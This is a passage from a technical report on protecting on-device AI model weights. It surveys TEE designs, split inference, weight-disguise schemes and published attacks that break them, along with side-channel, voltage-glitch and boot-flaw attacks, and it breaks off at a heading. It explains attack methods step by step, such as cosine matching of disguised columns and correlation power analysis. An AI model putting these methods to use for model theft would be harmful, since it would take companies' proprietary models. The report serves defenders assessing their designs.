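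### Google's AISeal

On October 7, Google announced a system of this kind for Android, called AISeal (Ang and Jiang, 2026, *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI*). It uses pKVM to create a protected virtual machine that several AI services can share, which uses less memory than giving each its own.

AISeal's stated purpose is to protect the user's data even if an attacker takes over Android completely. An assistant might build an index of someone's emails, messages and calendar, which would be a valuable target for malware. AISeal's database encrypts this information in storage, and internal controls limit what each service can see. In Ang and Jiang's example, an assistant searches the database and summarizes the user's schedule inside the virtual machine, and only the finished answer goes back to Android.

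When AISeal was announced, its support for running models was still planned. Ang and Jiang say that inference will come through "future integrations with AICore", the component that already provides Gemini Nano to apps. The database is further along, with Google's AppSearch as the reference version. AISeal's launch therefore does not show that Gemini Nano's weights are already in isolated memory.

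Isolating the index also leaves other copies of the data exposed. If an email app runs in ordinary Android, malware that controls Android can still read the messages there. But it should not be able to get the assistant's combined record of all the user's apps.

### Choosing a design

A developer's control over the device often determines where the model can run, before speed becomes a consideration. A camera maker can sign its own TrustZone application and reserve more than 32 MB at start-up, so TrustZone is a reasonable place for a 29 MB model that runs all day. A phone app developer can do neither, and depends on the phone maker or Google to offer an isolated environment that accepts outside models.

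For a language model, a phone maker should prefer a design that can isolate individual memory pages, unless the model is small enough to keep permanently in secure memory. The accelerator needs its own address table, so that the hypervisor can restrict which memory the accelerator reads, and a reliable way to clear any data left inside it. If the chip lacks either, a protected virtual machine like ASGARD's cannot share the accelerator safely.

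These designs suit some models poorly. *TZ-LLM* loads every part of a model even when a request needs only some of them. Apple's larger on-device model, which has 20 billion weights but uses at most 4 billion at a time, would lose much of its memory saving if loaded this way. A model with many operations that the accelerator does not support may spend too much time switching in and out of a virtual machine. This switching time is worth measuring before committing to a design.

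The threat statement may also rule out full isolation as the main defense. In *FlexServe* and the CCA study, an ordinary app still supplies the input and receives the answer, so malware that controls Android can read both. Neither design would meet the household's claim for the security camera. All four research designs leave physical and side-channel attacks out of scope, and these are central to the maker's claim against a buyer with measuring equipment.

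Finally, a chip maker may refuse to let isolated code use the accelerator. A small classifier might still run fast enough on the main processor, but a large language model probably would not. The developer then has to consider putting only part of the model in the TEE.

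## Splitting the model between isolated hardware and a faster processor

Partitioned inference runs part of a model in the TEE and the rest on an unprotected processor. The goal, as described in *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023), is that someone who controls the whole phone should learn no more from the exposed part than from the model's answers. The split should turn white-box access, where the attacker can read the model's internals, into black-box access, where they see only inputs and outputs.

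Data centers have less need to split a model this way. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Hopper processors can isolate a language model themselves, with less than 7% overhead for most requests. Phones and cameras rarely have accelerators that can do this.

### Choosing what stays inside

The simplest splits put some layers in the TEE and leave the others readable. DarkneTZ, which Oesch and colleagues use as their example, places selected layers in Arm's TrustZone. Other designs keep only small operations in the TEE and send the large multiplications outside with disguised weights. The TEE then corrects the results.

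Zhang and colleagues sorted ten published designs into five groups and tested one from each, using the settings from the original papers. ReLU, which appears twice in the table, replaces negative numbers with zero.

| What stays in the TEE | Design tested | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Layers near the output | DarkneTZ | The last layer |
| Layers near the input | Serdab | The first four layers |
| The largest weights | Magnitude | 1% of the weights and the ReLU steps |
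| Randomly chosen middle layers | Soter | 20% of the layers, with the other layers' weights multiplied by a secret number |
| The steps between large multiplications | ShadowNet | All the ReLU steps, with disguised weights outside |

### Slalom checks the arithmetic but exposes the weights

The benchmark leaves out Slalom, an early design, because it is not meant to hide the model, but many later designs borrow from its method.

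A typical layer multiplies an input X by a table of weights W. In Slalom, the TEE hides the input from the accelerator by adding random numbers R to it and sending only X + R. The accelerator returns XW + RW, and the TEE subtracts RW, which it has already calculated, to get XW. For example, if the input is 5, the weight is 3 and the random number is 40, the accelerator receives 45 and returns 135, and the TEE subtracts 120 to get 15.

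The TEE also has to check that the accelerator did the multiplication correctly. Slalom uses Freivalds' algorithm, which multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of numbers and compares the results. A wrong result is very unlikely to pass. For two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, the check takes about three million multiplications, compared with a billion to multiply the matrices in the ordinary way.

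Slalom protects the user's input and the correctness of the answer but not the weights, because the accelerator works with the real W. It is also slow, because data must enter and leave the TEE at every layer. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a 14-times slowdown for ResNet-18, a small image classifier.

### How much the early splits gave away

Companies often fine-tune a public pretrained model, which means training it further on their own data. An attacker can download the same public model, an advantage that earlier evaluations overlooked.

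Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker the public model, everything outside the TEE, and fewer queries than 1% of the number of training examples. The attacker combined the exposed parts with the public model to build a surrogate, an imitation of the protected model, and then trained it on the protected model's answers.

The baseline was the accuracy of the attacker's surrogate model when the target model ran entirely inside the TEE. The surrogate was 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as that baseline against the five splits, and 4.24 times as accurate with no protection. The attacker therefore kept roughly 85% to 90% of the gain over the baseline that an unprotected model would have given.

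They did somewhat better at protecting training data. When the attacker tried to tell whether a particular example had been in the training set, accuracy was 1.16 to 1.28 times the baseline, compared with 1.36 times for an unprotected model.

Putting more layers in the TEE helps, but Zhang and colleagues found no setting that worked generally, because the amount a developer had to hide for a given level of security varied widely between models and datasets. The developer would have to rerun the attacks for each new model, which takes a lot of work, and might still miss a stronger attack.

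These results assume that the app shows only the model's final label. Zhang and colleagues found this to be true of all 24 popular Android apps they checked. SkinLearn, however, displays a confidence score, which gives an attacker more information to train on.

### Splitting before training

Fine-tuning can change weights anywhere in a model, so there may be no small secret part to separate afterwards. TEESlice, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in response, separates the private part before training. The developer takes a public model as a fixed backbone, attaches small private slices to it, and trains only the slices on private data. The slices run in the TEE and the backbone runs on the accelerator. Because the backbone is already public, an attacker who copies it gets none of the private weights.

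The slices have to be small enough for the TEE without making the model less accurate. TEESlice trains large slices, then removes pieces as long as the loss of accuracy stays below a set limit. In tests, attackers did no better against TEESlice than against a model entirely inside the TEE. Zhang and colleagues report that it achieved this with less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier splits.

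They also report no overall loss of accuracy, but results for individual models vary. When Mao and colleagues tested TEESlice on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 74.68% to 71.53%, while the accuracy of AlexNet, an older model, rose from 55.63% to 60.11%. Data still has to pass between the slices and the backbone many times during each run.

TEESlice's main drawback arises during development, because a company cannot apply it to a finished model without training again. A company that trains its models from scratch also has no public backbone to expose safely.

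### The algebra of disguised weights

A company that wants to keep its existing model can try to disguise the weights instead. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, describe what these schemes have in common. The TEE turns the weights W into a disguised version W̃ and releases it. The accelerator calculates XW̃, and the TEE applies a correction that recovers XW. The correction must be exact and take much less work than calculating XW in the TEE.

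That second condition rules out the most obvious disguise, in which the TEE adds a different random number to every weight, so that W̃ = W + R. To recover XW from XW̃, the TEE has to subtract XR. But R is as large as W and has no pattern, so calculating XR takes as much work as the original multiplication, and the TEE saves nothing by offloading the layer.

Practical schemes use disguises with a pattern that lets the TEE correct the output with little computation. The table shows how many multiplications the TEE needs to correct one token's output from a 768-by-768 layer, the size used in BERT-Base, a common text model.

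| Disguise | What the TEE does to the weights | Multiplications to correct | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Shuffles the columns | 0 | TransLinkGuard |
| Scaling | Multiplies each column by a secret number | 768 | Soter, TSQP |
| Low-rank mask | Adds a table built from a few secret columns (two here) | 3,072 | LoRO |
| Sparse mask | Changes a few of the weights (1% here) | About 5,900 | Magnitude, NNSplitter |
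| Dense random mask | Changes every weight independently | 589,824, the same as the layer itself | Not practical |

NNSplitter changes about 0.002% of the weights, far fewer than assumed in the table, and keeps the original values in the TEE. This is meant to make the exposed model useless on its own, but nearly all the weights outside the TEE are unchanged.

Designers can combine these disguises, and ArrowCloak uses three of them. Zhou and colleagues proved that any combination of the four practical ones that is efficient enough to use reduces to one formula, (W + S + L)DΠ, where S is a sparse mask, L a low-rank mask, D a scaling and Π a permutation. Repeating the same operations does not produce a new kind of disguise, so an attack on the formula threatens every scheme built from these operations.

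#### A two-column example

Each column of weights produces one of a layer's outputs. Suppose a public model has a layer with the columns (1, 0) and (1, 2). A company fine-tunes the model, and the columns become (1.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 2.1). The TEE swaps them, multiplies the new first column by 3 and the new second column by 0.5, and releases (2.7, 6.3) and (0.55, 0.05).

The TEE can easily correct the output. If the input is (2, 1), the accelerator returns 11.7 and 1.15. The TEE divides these by 3 and 0.5, swaps them back, and gets 2.3 and 3.9, the same values the private columns would have given.

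The disguise is also easy to undo. The cosine of the angle between two columns is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Multiplying a column by a positive number changes its length but not its direction, and swapping columns changes neither. The attacker therefore compares each exposed column with each public one:

| Exposed column | Cosine with public (1, 0) | Cosine with public (1, 2) |
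|---|---|---|
| (2.7, 6.3) | 0.394 | 0.998 |
| (0.55, 0.05) | 0.996 | 0.526 |

The first exposed column clearly comes from the second public column, and the second exposed column from the first public one. If the attacker rescales each exposed column to the length of its public match, the results are about (1.00, 0.09) and (0.88, 2.06). These are close to the private columns, and a little training can correct the lengths.

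In a real layer, each column has hundreds of numbers. Unrelated columns of that size are usually close to perpendicular, so the correct match tends to stand out more clearly than in this example.

### A cycle of breaks and repairs

#### ArrowMatch and ArrowCloak

*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes ArrowMatch, an attack that works much like the example. It matches columns by direction, then uses the model's answers to estimate their lengths. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ArrowMatch exposed the same weakness in five widely used schemes.

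Wang and colleagues also proposed a fix, ArrowCloak. Before shuffling the columns, the TEE creates one secret column and adds a different multiple of it to each of the others. This changes the columns' directions, so comparing them with the public model no longer reveals the match. Correcting the output takes little computation because the only extra multiplication the TEE has to do is of the input by the secret column.

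ArrowCloak brought ArrowMatch close to the black-box baseline. Wang and colleagues report that, on a real Intel processor with a TEE, it reduced the overhead by a factor of 2.83 compared with running the whole model inside the TEE. They also argue that recovering the weights would be as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a mathematical problem that underlies much modern cryptography.

#### Precomputed noise

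*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, February 2026) describes an attack on a different shortcut. TransLinkGuard shuffles the weights, so at one point in each layer the TEE must shuffle the data to match. To hide the shuffle, the TEE adds random noise to the data, as Slalom does, and later subtracts the noise's effect.

Calculating that effect for new noise each time is very slow. With Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, Saini and colleagues measured a wait of 187 seconds for the first token after a 128-token prompt. A faster version prepares ten noise columns and their effects in advance, then mixes them in random proportions for each request. This cut the wait to 3.61 seconds.

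But every mixture of ten columns stays within the same ten dimensions, while the data in that layer has 14,336. Imagine noise that can push a point north, south, east or west but never up or down. However random the noise is, the point's height is always accurate. The attack finds the clean dimensions in two steps:

1. The attacker gives the TEE inputs made entirely of zeros. What comes out is pure noise, and a little over ten samples are enough to identify all the directions the noise can take.
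2. The attacker sends inputs with a single 1 in a different position each time, removes the noise, and sees where the TEE moved the 1. This reveals the secret shuffle.

Recovering one layer's shuffle took about 6.2 minutes for Llama 3 8B and 101 minutes for a model with 405 billion weights. The recovered 8B model matched the original's score of 82.34% on a test of school mathematics. It also ran at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version, because it no longer needed the TEE. Preparing more noise columns only made the attack take longer.

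This attack works without a public base model, so training from scratch does not prevent it. The attacker must be able to choose what enters the TEE partway through the model, and the attack applies only to versions of the protocol that reuse noise. Saini and colleagues ran it on their own simulation of the protocol.

The same flaw undermines one way of checking the accelerator. Soter and TSQP mix test inputs with known answers into the real data, but build every test from a small fixed set, ten in Soter's case. In simulations, an attacker could learn to recognize the tests, answer them correctly and falsify everything else.

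#### The break of ArrowCloak

In August 2026, Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can use ArrowCloak's shared column to get around its disguise. In a simplified example, two private columns are (1.1, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9, 0.3), and the disguise adds 40 to the last number of the first and 70 to the last number of the second. The results, (1.1, 0.1, 40.2) and (0.1, 0.9, 70.3), point in almost the same direction, so ArrowMatch fails. But an attacker who notices this shared direction can ignore the last number and use the first two to work out which column is which.

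ArrowRevelio uses singular value decomposition to find the shared direction in a real layer. It removes that direction from both the exposed and the public weights, then pairs up all the columns at once to maximize their total similarity. Finally, it estimates how much of the secret column the TEE added to each column and subtracts it. The attack never queries the protected model.

Across six combinations of model and task, ArrowRevelio matched between 99.92% and 100% of the columns. A recovered version of BERT-Base gave the same answer as the protected model on 99.54% of movie-review sentences, and the whole attack took under 12 seconds. A recovered image classifier agreed with the protected one less often, at 94.39%, and recovered image generators produced images with the same main subjects but different details. Liu and colleagues assumed the attacker had the exact public model the company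 started from. The largest language model they tested was GPT-2, which is small by current standards.

They also found several gaps in the argument linking ArrowCloak to Learning with Errors, a hard problem. To show that ArrowCloak is hard to break, its designers needed to prove that anyone who could break it could also solve Learning with Errors. The designers had only rewritten ArrowCloak's equation in a similar form, and even then its numbers did not have the independent, random distribution that Learning with Errors requires.

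An obvious fix is to use more secret columns. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT-Base and counted the arithmetic the TEE would need for its corrections.

| Secret columns | Recovered model agrees with the original | Correction work, compared with running the protected multiplications in the TEE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.43% | 50% |
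| 512 | 48.05% | 100% |

The task has only two possible answers, so 48% is about what guessing would achieve. The disguise becomes fully effective only when it doesn't reduce the TEE's computation at all.

#### Collapse and the extended scheme

Zhou and colleagues published Collapse, an attack on the general formula, in September 2026. Many schemes change their disguise regularly so that an attacker cannot study one version for long, and Collapse exploits these changes. It compares at least four disguised versions of the same weights, works out which columns correspond, and separates the changing masks from the unchanging weights. It then compares the result with the public model and finishes with a small amount of training. Changing the disguise more often can therefore make the weights easier to recover.

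Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on four models, the largest with 1.5 billion weights. They applied it to the disguises from NNSplitter, LoRO, TSQP, TransLinkGuard and ArrowCloak, and to the full formula. The surrogates averaged about 90% accuracy, compared with 91.1% for an attacker who had the real weights and 62.5% for one who had only the public model and the same training data. A simpler attack, which continued training from the disguised weights, reached only about 40%, which helps explain why the schemes had looked safe.

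The extended scheme blends columns instead of only shuffling and scaling them, so each exposed column combines two private ones. It also blends the rows and changes the input to match. Under the Collapse attack, average surrogate accuracy fell to 62.2%, almost the same as without access to the disguised weights.

Results for individual models vary around that average. For one model with 490 million weights, the surrogate was still 1.31 times as accurate as the black-box baseline. More importantly, Zhou and colleagues used Collapse without adapting it to the new scheme, and they do not claim that the scheme would survive an attack that targets it.

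The extended scheme isn't fast yet either. In the prototype, one of BERT-Base's 12 blocks took 903 milliseconds to process a long input, about the same as with ArrowCloak. The accelerator's arithmetic took less than 5 milliseconds of that. Nearly all the rest was spent disguising data, moving it in and out of the TEE, and correcting results. The part inside the TEE was written in Python, so a careful implementation could be much faster.

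### Other current designs

Mao and colleagues' design, Amulet, uses dense random masks without the usual overhead. It multiplies each layer's weights on both sides by random matrices, chosen so that the mask on one layer's output matches the input mask built into the next layer. The TEE masks the input once, the accelerator runs the entire masked model without corrections between layers, and the TEE unmasks the final output.

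Steps such as ReLU do not work on data blended in this way, so Amulet expands the data into larger tables, applies the step there, and shrinks the result again. On a laptop, models protected by Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long to run as unprotected ones, but were 8 to 9 times as fast as models run entirely in the TEE. The extra tables increased the size of ResNet-50 from 90 MB to 266 MB.

Amulet also needs new random material for every run, which took about 0.7 seconds to prepare for the smallest version of GPT-2. The device can prepare this material while idle, but a chatbot normally runs its model once for each token, so it could use up the prepared material quickly.

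Mao and colleagues support Amulet with a proof that the disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals, and a comparison showing that the two look statistically different. That conclusion of the proof is too strong, because multiplying a table by invertible tables never changes its rank, the number of linearly independent columns, so the disguised weights reveal at least that. This leak may be harmless, but ArrowCloak also came with a mathematical argument, and Amulet's evaluation measured speed, accuracy and storage rather than resistance to an actual attack.

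Two other designs hide only the most sensitive parts of the model. *TensorShield* (2025) selects critical blocks of weights for the TEE. It reports running 5.85 times as fast as earlier schemes on average and using 58.66% less energy, while fully defending against model theft and attempts to identify training data.

*AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is for large models that a company has customized with adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on private data. Placing all the adapters in the TEE, an approach similar to TEESlice, would require a great deal of data transfer. AegisGuard adds noise during training to find which adapters would help a thief most, then trims these and keeps only them in the TEE. Surrogates reached about 39% accuracy, the same as when all the adapters were protected. AegisGuard ran two to three times as fast as earlier splits and used a quarter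 of the TEE memory.

The early splits failed because they left privately trained weights readable, and TensorShield and AegisGuard both still leave some readable. These two may choose better which weights to protect, but their choice has to withstand attacks other than the ones used to make it.

ArrowCloak and the TransLinkGuard version with reused noise both failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed around the defense. The extended scheme has been tested only against an attack built for its predecessors. Saini, Liu, Zhou and their colleagues did not test their attacks on Amulet, TensorShield or AegisGuard, so their results provide no evidence that those three designs are safe.

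### Questions to ask of a split design

A developer considering one of these designs can learn a lot by asking its supplier a few questions:

- **Does anything outside the TEE depend on private training data?** If not, as with TEESlice's backbone, copying it gains the attacker little. If so, the design relies on a disguise or on choosing the right parts to hide.
- **What did the attacker have in the tests?** They should have had the public base model, all the exposed weights and a realistic number of queries. The supplier should give results for each model, since an average can hide a failure.
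- **What does the TEE reuse?** Noise, secret columns and test inputs all saved work by repeating a pattern, and the pattern became the weakness.
- **What can someone learn by comparing several versions?** The buyer with three security cameras may have three different disguises of one model, which is the kind of material Collapse uses.
- **Has anyone designed an attack specifically for this scheme?** Resisting last year's attack is weak evidence. The camera maker's claim allows a buyer 28 days, and ArrowRevelio needed seconds.
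- **Can the accelerator return false results?** Most of these schemes assume that it follows instructions and only try to stop it from revealing the weights. A camera that has to resist tampering also needs a check such as Freivalds' algorithm.
- **What does the speed figure include, and on what hardware?** Saini, Mao and Zhou and their colleagues all used Intel's TEE in laptops or servers. A phone with TrustZone has a different processor and often less protected memory, so the developer should measure the complete system on the actual device, including data transfers and any preparation before each run.

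## Checking the hardware against physical attack and its own software flaws

A TEE stops other software from reading the weights, but the chip still has to calculate with them. Each calculation slightly changes the chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions. Someone who holds the device can measure these changes, a kind of leak known as a side channel, without breaking into any software.

The maker of the security camera wants to protect its model from a buyer who has three cameras, 28 days and up to 1 million measurement traces. It therefore has to find out what the buyer could learn from those traces, and whether a flaw in the start-up code or the TEE would let the buyer get the model without them.

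### How arithmetic gives away a weight

An image classifier spends much of its time on convolution, in which the chip multiplies a small grid of weights by a patch of the image and adds up the results. It cannot do this in one step, so it keeps a running total called a partial sum. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, a paper presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, give the simplest version of the calculation:

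```
s_j = s_(j−1) + w_j × x_j
```

Here s_(j−1) is the old total, x_j is an input the attacker knows, and w_j is a secret weight. Each step adds only one unknown weight, so the attacker can guess its value, compute the total each guess would produce for many inputs, and see which guess best predicts the measured signal.

To make the prediction, the attacker needs a rule that connects numbers to signals. One common rule is that the signal grows with the number of 1s in the new total's binary form. Another is that it grows with the number of bits that change when the new total overwrites the old one.

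Suppose the secret weight is 3 and the old total is 0. The signals in this example are made up.

| Input | 1s in the total if the weight is 3 | If it is 5 | If it is 7 | Measured signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.9 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 11 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Correlation with the signal | 0.98 | −0.91 | −0.65 | |

The guess of 3 fits best, but 6 would fit equally well because doubling a binary number shifts its digits without changing how many are 1s. The attacker can tell 3 from 6 at the next step, when the old total is no longer zero. Once certain of the first weight, the attacker knows the new total and can start on the second weight.

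Real signals contain far more noise than this because thousands of other operations happen on the chip at the same time, so attackers need many traces.

### What researchers have recovered from real chips

*BarraCUDA* attacked two of Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers common in drones, robots and smart cameras. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) returned to the newer board and also tried to pick up signals from a desktop graphics card across a room. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) targeted Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for running models on devices.

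| Attack and target | Access | Traces and time | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BarraCUDA*, Jetson Nano | Probe beside the chip, with the heat sink removed | Up to 20 million traces, 10 days to record and 1 to 2 days to align | 9,564 weights and biases from the first two layers |
| *BarraCUDA*, Jetson Orin Nano | Same | Up to 3 million traces, 1 day to record and 1 day to align | 316 weights from the first layer |
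| *Kraken*, Jetson Orin Nano | Probe over the chip | 100,000 to 300,000 traces on average | All 288 weights in the first layer of a small test model |
| *Kraken*, RTX 4090 graphics card | Antenna 1 meter away, behind glass | 2 million traces | A short list of likely values for single weights |
| *TPUXtract*, Edge TPU | Probe over the chip, and the ability to load other models | One trace per candidate, about 3 hours per layer | Layer settings, but no weights |

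*BarraCUDA* assumes that the attacker knows the model's architecture and has an identical board to practice on. After the recording, finding each 16-bit weight took about six minutes. At that rate, a million weights would take more than 11 years on one machine, although an attacker can split the work across many machines. The team judged that recovering a full model was beyond its own computing resources but not those of a well-funded company or government. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access. That advice doesn't help a camera maker when the attacker is a customer, because the customer has the camera.

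*Kraken* needs fewer traces because it uses more information from each one. The chip multiplies the same weight by many inputs at once, so the attacker can add up the predicted signals from those multiplications. The attacker can also combine several moments in the same trace. The paper gives both 100,000 and 300,000 as the average number of traces needed, and a camera that processes 10 images a second would produce 300,000 in just over eight hours.

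If the security camera used this chip, the maker's claim could therefore fail, because recovering any single layer is enough to disprove it. The attack would still be harder for the buyer to carry out on the camera. *Kraken* set most of the inputs to zero so that each result depended on one weight, which is much easier when feeding numbers directly to a test board than when pointing a camera at things. A tester would also have to check whether suitable equipment fits the $10,000 budget.

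#### Architecture and images from the Edge TPU

*TPUXtract* can supply the architecture that a weight attack needs. The attacker runs candidate layers on the same device, records the emissions from each, and chooses the one whose emissions best match the protected model's. A layer has 5,530 possible settings, and the attack identified them with an average accuracy of 99.91% across 18 models. Its mistakes were small, such as reporting 963 nodes in a layer that had 965. At three hours per layer, a 75-layer version of ResNet-50 would take just over nine days to extract.

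The 99.91% does not include every connection between layers. Where a layer joined the outputs of two earlier ones, Kurian and colleagues sometimes had to assume that the attacker would guess which two. The attacker also could not load candidate models onto a camera that runs only models signed by its maker.

An attacker can also use the same accelerator's emissions to recover the user's data. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues reconstructed images that an Edge TPU had processed, using several model architectures. They first learned how known images affected the signal, then used a generative neural network to turn new signals into pictures. Such a network can invent plausible details, so even a clear picture may contain some that did not come from the device. The household's claim for the camera excludes physical access, but the maker of a fingerprint reader or medical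 scanner may need to consider this attack.

#### A language model at a distance

The *Kraken* experiment on the desktop card used Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. The team assumed the attacker already knew seven neighboring weights, then searched for the eighth among 5,106 possible values. In three tests, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth. The team says exploiting this leak is not yet practical.

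One of its arguments still matters for edge devices. If a company has customized an open model with an adapter, the attacker needs only the adapter's weights, which is considerably less work. But a language model converts each token into a fixed set of numbers, so the attacker cannot choose convenient inputs as the team did with the image model.

### Why a whole model is much harder

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) found that deeper layers need more traces than early ones. The earlier *BarraCUDA* team, which included three of the same authors, had expected no increase. The later study simulated an attacker who could measure the chip without noise. This attacker needed fewer than 10 traces to recover the key of AES, a standard encryption method. Copying an image classifier well enough to match its accuracy took 5,000 traces for a model with 8 layers and 20,000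 for one with 11. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers by the study's count, 200,000 traces were not enough.

A classifier gradually discards information it doesn't need, so the values in its deeper layers vary less from one image to the next. If the inputs to a layer hardly change, different guesses for a weight predict similar signals, which makes the correct guess harder to identify. Using realistic images instead of random noise helps because they produce more variety in the deeper layers.

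Rounding also hides information from the attacker. In the 16-bit format that many models use, the next number after 8 is 8.0078. If the running total is 8, adding 0.001 or 0.003 leaves it at exactly 8, so the attacker cannot tell which weight the chip used. Recovering even simple models exactly could take more than 150,000 noise-free traces. With a realistic amount of noise, the first layer alone needed more than 10 million.

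That last figure is consistent with *BarraCUDA*'s 20 million traces for 16-bit weights on the Jetson Nano. The attacks on the Orin Nano needed far fewer traces, but they targeted weights stored as 8-bit whole numbers, which have only 256 possible values and avoid this rounding problem. Quantizing a model to save space may therefore make its first layer easier to steal. In deeper layers, the chip usually combines four 8-bit weights in one step, so the attacker has to consider about 4.3 billion combinations unless some of the inputs are zero.

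A buyer seems unlikely to recover the camera's entire model within the budget, but there is a substantial chance of recovering the first layer. The first layer of an image model often detects simple things like edges, so the maker may decide that losing it is acceptable. If so, the maker should change the claim before the test.

### Making a chip accept the wrong software

Voltage glitching is a form of fault injection in which the attacker briefly lowers the chip's supply voltage. If the drop is timed correctly, the processor may continue as though a failed signature check had succeeded.

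In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues describe a physical attack on the fourth version of the computer that runs Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Like other devices with verified boot, this computer checks a root certificate against a hash stored in the chip. The researchers replaced the certificate with their own and disturbed the voltage during that check. When the chip accepted the certificate, the later checks accepted software that the researchers had signed.

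The attack succeeded in 292 of 60,083 attempts, or about one in 206. The equipment made about 33 attempts a second, so the attack succeeded roughly every six seconds. The researchers measured this on only one chip.

The researchers list the key that decrypts Autopilot's model weights among the secrets an attacker can extract, but they do not show any decrypted weights. Tesla's design decrypts the weights only in protected memory belonging to the neural processor, but someone with the key and the encrypted file could decrypt them on another computer. The key was exposed because a processor on the chip held it in working memory. The chip's root keys seemed safe, and the researchers recommend keeping keys in hardware slots that software can use but not read.

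Chip makers have long known about voltage glitching. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) used it to defeat all the start-up protection on an Nvidia chip found in an earlier Tesla Autopilot computer and in Mercedes-Benz vehicles. Kühnapfel and colleagues found that mostly the same attack worked on the third and fourth versions of Tesla's computer, and that the fourth had no new defenses.

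An attacker can sometimes cause faults without touching the chip. Oesch and colleagues cite CLKSCREW and Plundervolt, two older attacks that used software to misuse a processor's power controls and break TrustZone and Intel's TEE. Some chips have voltage and temperature sensors and erase their keys if they detect tampering, but an attacker could deliberately trigger this defense to disable a heart monitor or a satellite.

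### Flaws in start-up code and TEEs

A software flaw in the trusted part of a device can give an attacker the same secrets with no probe or soldering iron.

#### MediaTek's start-up code

MediaTek's March 2026 *Product Security Bulletin* listed a flaw, CVE-2026-20435, in the preloader, an early start-up program, on 35 chips. It allowed someone to read identifiers unique to the device. Android Authority's *Security researchers broke into a MediaTek-powered Nothing phone in just 45 seconds* reports that researchers at Ledger, a company that makes hardware for storing cryptocurrency, exploited the flaw by connecting a CMF Phone 1 to a laptop. Without starting Android, they recovered the phone's PIN, decrypted its storage and extracted the secrets of several cryptocurrency wallets. The Block's *Ledger researchers expose Android flaw enabling wallet seed theft in seconds* adds that the attack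 extracts, over USB, the keys that protect the phone's disk encryption.

A model file protected only by the phone's disk encryption would be as readable as the wallets, though Ledger did not try to steal a model. An app that also encrypts the model with its own key could add protection, depending on where it stores that key.

MediaTek rated the flaw Medium. *CVE-2026-20435* (2026), from Croatia's national cybersecurity team, CERT.hr, gives it a score of 4.6 out of 10, which takes into account that the attacker needs to hold the phone. That requirement doesn't lower the risk for a model owner worried about the phone's buyer, who always has the phone.

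Ledger blamed both MediaTek's chips and Trustonic's TEE software. In Android Authority's *That major MediaTek security flaw may have affected more Android phones*, Trustonic replied that the same version of its software doesn't have this problem on other companies' chips. It also declined to confirm that the CMF phone uses its software. MediaTek's bulletin supports Trustonic's account, since it places the flaw in the preloader, and MediaTek sent phone makers the fix in January without changing Trustonic's software.

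#### An old trusted application

Rollback protection for the operating system does not automatically cover the programs inside a TEE. Nebelwelt's *Not To Be Trusted* describes how researchers demonstrated the consequences on a Xiaomi Redmi Note 11S in December 2025. After obtaining root access through Xiaomi's own process for developers, which took about a week, they gave the TEE an old version of a trusted application with a flaw that MediaTek had fixed long before. The old version still had a valid signature, and nothing checked its version number.

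The flaw let them run their own code inside the TEE. The application also had far more privileges than it needed, which let them access all of the phone's memory and take control of the secure monitor. They used this to make the phone accept any PIN and to extract a key for copy-protected video. They could also have read any model running in that TEE.

#### OP-TEE

OP-TEE, the open-source operating system for TrustZone, had several serious flaws in 2026 even though anyone can inspect its code. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-55954 · Op Tee · Optee Os* (2026) describes an off-by-one error in code that calculates SHA-3 hashes using a processor's special instructions. The error could make the code overwrite all the TEE kernel's memory beyond the hash data. It affected OP-TEE from version 3.21.0 until the fix in 4.11.0, on devices whose makers had enabled this feature. The severity score reflects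 only the risk of a crash, not the risk of leaking secrets.

Debian's *CVE-2026-71968* describes another flaw that could corrupt the same kernel's memory, but only if an attacker could load a signed trusted application. A third flaw, described in Debian's *CVE-2026-45614*, could reveal a private key. The OP-TEE project fixed this third flaw in version 4.11.0. Debian, which distributes its own builds, added the fix to a package still numbered 4.10.0 and left its stable release vulnerable. A device maker therefore has to check which fixes its build contains, because the version number may not show this.

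#### A cheaper way into a Jetson board

The Jetson boards could also be attacked without an electromagnetic probe. ONEKEY's *Secure Boot Bypass on NVIDIA Jetson for Linux* (2026) explains that a signed start-up script ran part of an unprotected settings file as a command. Someone with physical access could use this to gain full control early in the start-up process, while a trusted application would still provide the disk's encryption key. Verified boot didn't prevent the attack because the vulnerable script was Nvidia's own signed code.

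ONEKEY, a security company, published the flaw in September, after Nvidia had patched three of the four affected software branches. A buyer who wanted the model from an unpatched Jetson camera would have had little reason to spend days recording traces. Testing for known software flaws first is also cheaper for the maker.

### Defenses against measurement, and their costs

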